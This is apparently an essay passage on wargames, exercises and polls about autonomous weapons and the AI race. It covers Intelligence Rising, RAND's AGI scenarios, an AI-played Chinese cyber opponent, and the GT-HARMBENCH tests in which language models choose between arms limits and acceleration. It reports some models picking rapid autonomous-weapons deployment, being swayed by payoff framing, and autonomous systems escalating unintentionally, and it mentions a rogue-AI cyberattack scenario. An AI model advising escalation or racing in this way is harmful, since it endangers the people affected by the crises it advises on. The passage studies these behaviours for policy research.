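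The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended, which is the danger Altmann and Sauer described in their example of two swarms. The game adds to their argument because human players ran into the problem while trying to manage a crisis. But a game's designers decide how its machines behave, and if they assume fast machines and imperfect judgement, unintended escalation becomes likely. The game is therefore better at showing how escalation might happen than how often it would.

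Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems. A government might declare that its weapons would now fire without waiting for permission, so that an enemy could not hope for hesitation. Like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, this is dangerous and works only if the other side notices. Outsiders usually can't see a software setting, so the enemy might miss a real change or disbelieve an announced one.

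This gives states a reason unrelated to combat performance to resist limits on autonomy. A rule that kept humans in the loop would deprive them of one way to make threats. It would also remove a dangerous temptation in a crisis, and states could still show resolve by moving ships or calling up reserves.

Crewed forces seemed to deter attacks better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an attacker expects a country to respond if its soldiers are killed. Yet the game also suggested that allies and enemies may not see a country as less committed when it replaces crewed systems. These findings are in some tension, and a single exploratory game cannot settle which matters more.

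The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to calm a crisis. This strengthens the case for an autonomous incidents agreement, under which uncrewed vessels would follow fixed rules without needing to interpret a captain's intentions.

### Playing out a race for advanced AI

Other games concern the wider AI rivalry. Intelligence Rising, a board game about possible futures, usually has four teams representing governments and technology companies. The companies tend to race each other, and they emphasise safety to governments but often neglect it internally, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI system.

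Facilitators have also seen players disrupt the supply of chips, which slowed AI development without stopping it and made the situation less stable. This fits the record of American export controls so far, but it is weak confirmation because the game's designers had read about chip controls and wrote the rules on how much a shortage slows a player. The facilitators' account also rests on what they noticed across many sessions, not on a controlled comparison.

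RAND runs shorter exercises about a crisis caused by AGI. Girven, who works on them, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that averages about 13 players. The players include policymakers, researchers and people from industry. RAND says they take the roles of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who expected the first country to get AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

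Burdette and Demelash would predict this from the history of preventive war, since they expect the greatest danger when leaders believe that the first state's lead will last. The exercise also shows that people looking at the same events can disagree about whether such a lead exists. A government that threatens sabotage at a dangerous moment would have to settle a similar disagreement about whether that moment had come, possibly without the usual checks on its decision.

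In another scenario, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, players faced a major cyberattack that might have come from a foreign state or a rogue AI. Over four runs, they emphasised the need to identify the attacker quickly to choose the right response. This counts against Hendrycks and Khoja's view that MAIM doesn't need an identifiable attacker, because officials who have just been attacked may care more about who did it than about halting their project.

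Four runs are too few to show how often officials would react in a particular way. A reaction that occurred in half of all such crises would appear in all four runs about 6 per cent of the time. The runs are also not fully independent, since they share a scenario and a facilitator's script.

Some war games now use an AI opponent. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes how members of the US House of Representatives considered responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the design of such a game, in which a bipartisan group played Washington and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 recorded cyber operations played Beijing. Both sides had to spread limited resources over ten possible targets, including ports and railways.

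An AI opponent is inexpensive to run and can play the same crisis many times, so researchers could change one detail and see how much the result changes. But an agent that learns from past operations will tend to behave like the attackers whose operations became public. It has no past war over Taiwan to learn from, and Chinese leaders might choose differently in one.

### Asking language models to limit or accelerate

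Language models can also play both sides of a game. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios, most of them versions of well-known games. They used another model, GPT-5.1, to write the scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks. In 490 scenarios, the players face a prisoner's dilemma.

One of these concerns autonomous weapons. The model plays the defence minister of a mid-sized state whose laboratories already fly prototype autonomous strike drones. The minister must choose between verifiable limits and rapid deployment while the main rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose rapid deployment.

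The pattern was similar across all the prisoner's dilemmas. When each model played against itself, the two copies reached the best joint result in 47 per cent of cases on average. The rate was 98 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 59 per cent for GPT-5.2, 8 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2 and 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. More capable models were not consistently more cooperative.

Cobben and colleagues treat mutual acceleration as a failure, although it is the self-interested choice in a game played only once. If Claude Opus 4.5 advised one minister and Grok 4.1 Fast advised the other, the models' usual choices would lead the first country to accept limits while the second built swarms. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, scores fell by 6 points on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

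The scenario also lets the minister choose only once, whereas restraint is possible in the repeated game because players can detect cheating and respond to it. The limits are supposed to be verifiable, yet the rival may "quietly accelerate", which it couldn't do for long if inspections worked well. A better test of regulation would let the models play many rounds and vary how soon each discovers cheating.

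The models' choices also depended heavily on how the games were presented. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models reached the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often in the games with the sharpest conflicts of interest. When they removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models chose the self-interested option about 91 per cent of the time. Horowitz's respondents also answered differently depending on the framing, but a government that asks a model for advice may not notice that a table of payoffs has made the model more aggressive.

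Cobben and colleagues then told six models that some form of help was available. The most effective form was a trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each side. It raised the rate of best joint outcomes across all the games by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. In games of chicken, contracts increased the rate of mutual crashes from 6 to 38 per cent, because a model that expected the other side to swerve often went straight.

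The mediator's success is probably a poor guide to diplomacy. In a prisoner's dilemma, a recommendation changes nobody's payoffs, so a self-interested government would ignore it, as states have ignored many United Nations recommendations. The models may have cooperated because they tend to follow advice in their instructions.

Comparisons with human players give another reason for caution. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared the choices of 107 national security experts with those of language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed broadly but differed significantly in the individual actions they chose. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From*, League and Dawson (2026) used AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. They argue that researchers don't yet know whether the model, the instructions or the rules of the game cause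 such players to escalate.

### Where answers, play and conduct disagree

In 2018 majorities in China (60 per cent) and Russia opposed autonomous weapons, according to Amnesty International USA. Russia has since helped to block negotiations, and China has avoided committing itself. Policy is closer to public opinion in India and Israel, where support for the weapons was highest in that poll and the governments also resist binding rules. But public opinion cannot explain most of the differences in policy between states. In the 2026 survey, differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI, and the rest was among people within each country.

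Answering a poll requires no commitment, and few voters choose a government because of its policy on autonomous weapons. Citizens of China and Russia have little chance to choose their government at all. The 61 per cent who oppose these weapons could therefore put pressure on governments, but campaigners still have to organise them, as they did with opponents of landmines.

Soldiers' opinions might matter more than the public's. Carpenter's *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013) found that people with military connections opposed these weapons more than the general public did, and that active-duty troops opposed them most. That fits Scharre's account of senior officers who want to keep control. But active-duty troops are about half a per cent of American adults, so a typical national sample of 1,000 would include about five. The finding also predates the war in Ukraine,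 which made drones essential to many armies.

Players in games appear readier to use force than real governments are. In Intelligence Rising, some players attack the leading AI power, whereas no state is known to have attacked a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme in peacetime. Nobody dies in a game, and players know it will end that day. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known final round, racing is the best choice in that round, so players who expect this have less reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. Real governments don't know when their rivalry will end, which gives them more reason to protect an agreement.

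Games can also make disputes look easier to settle than they are. In Intelligence Rising, players representing American technology companies and officials often clash over autonomous weapons but eventually agree on policy or resources. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic went to court instead. The players may have compromised because a team that refuses to make a deal has nothing to do for the rest of the game.

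The experiments fit the historical record better on cyberattacks. Americans were less willing to respond to them with force, and Iran, which fired missiles after the 2025 air strikes, is not known to have done so in response to Stuxnet. One case is not much evidence, and Iran was weaker than the countries it blamed, but the contrast suggests that covert sabotage carries less risk of war than bombing.
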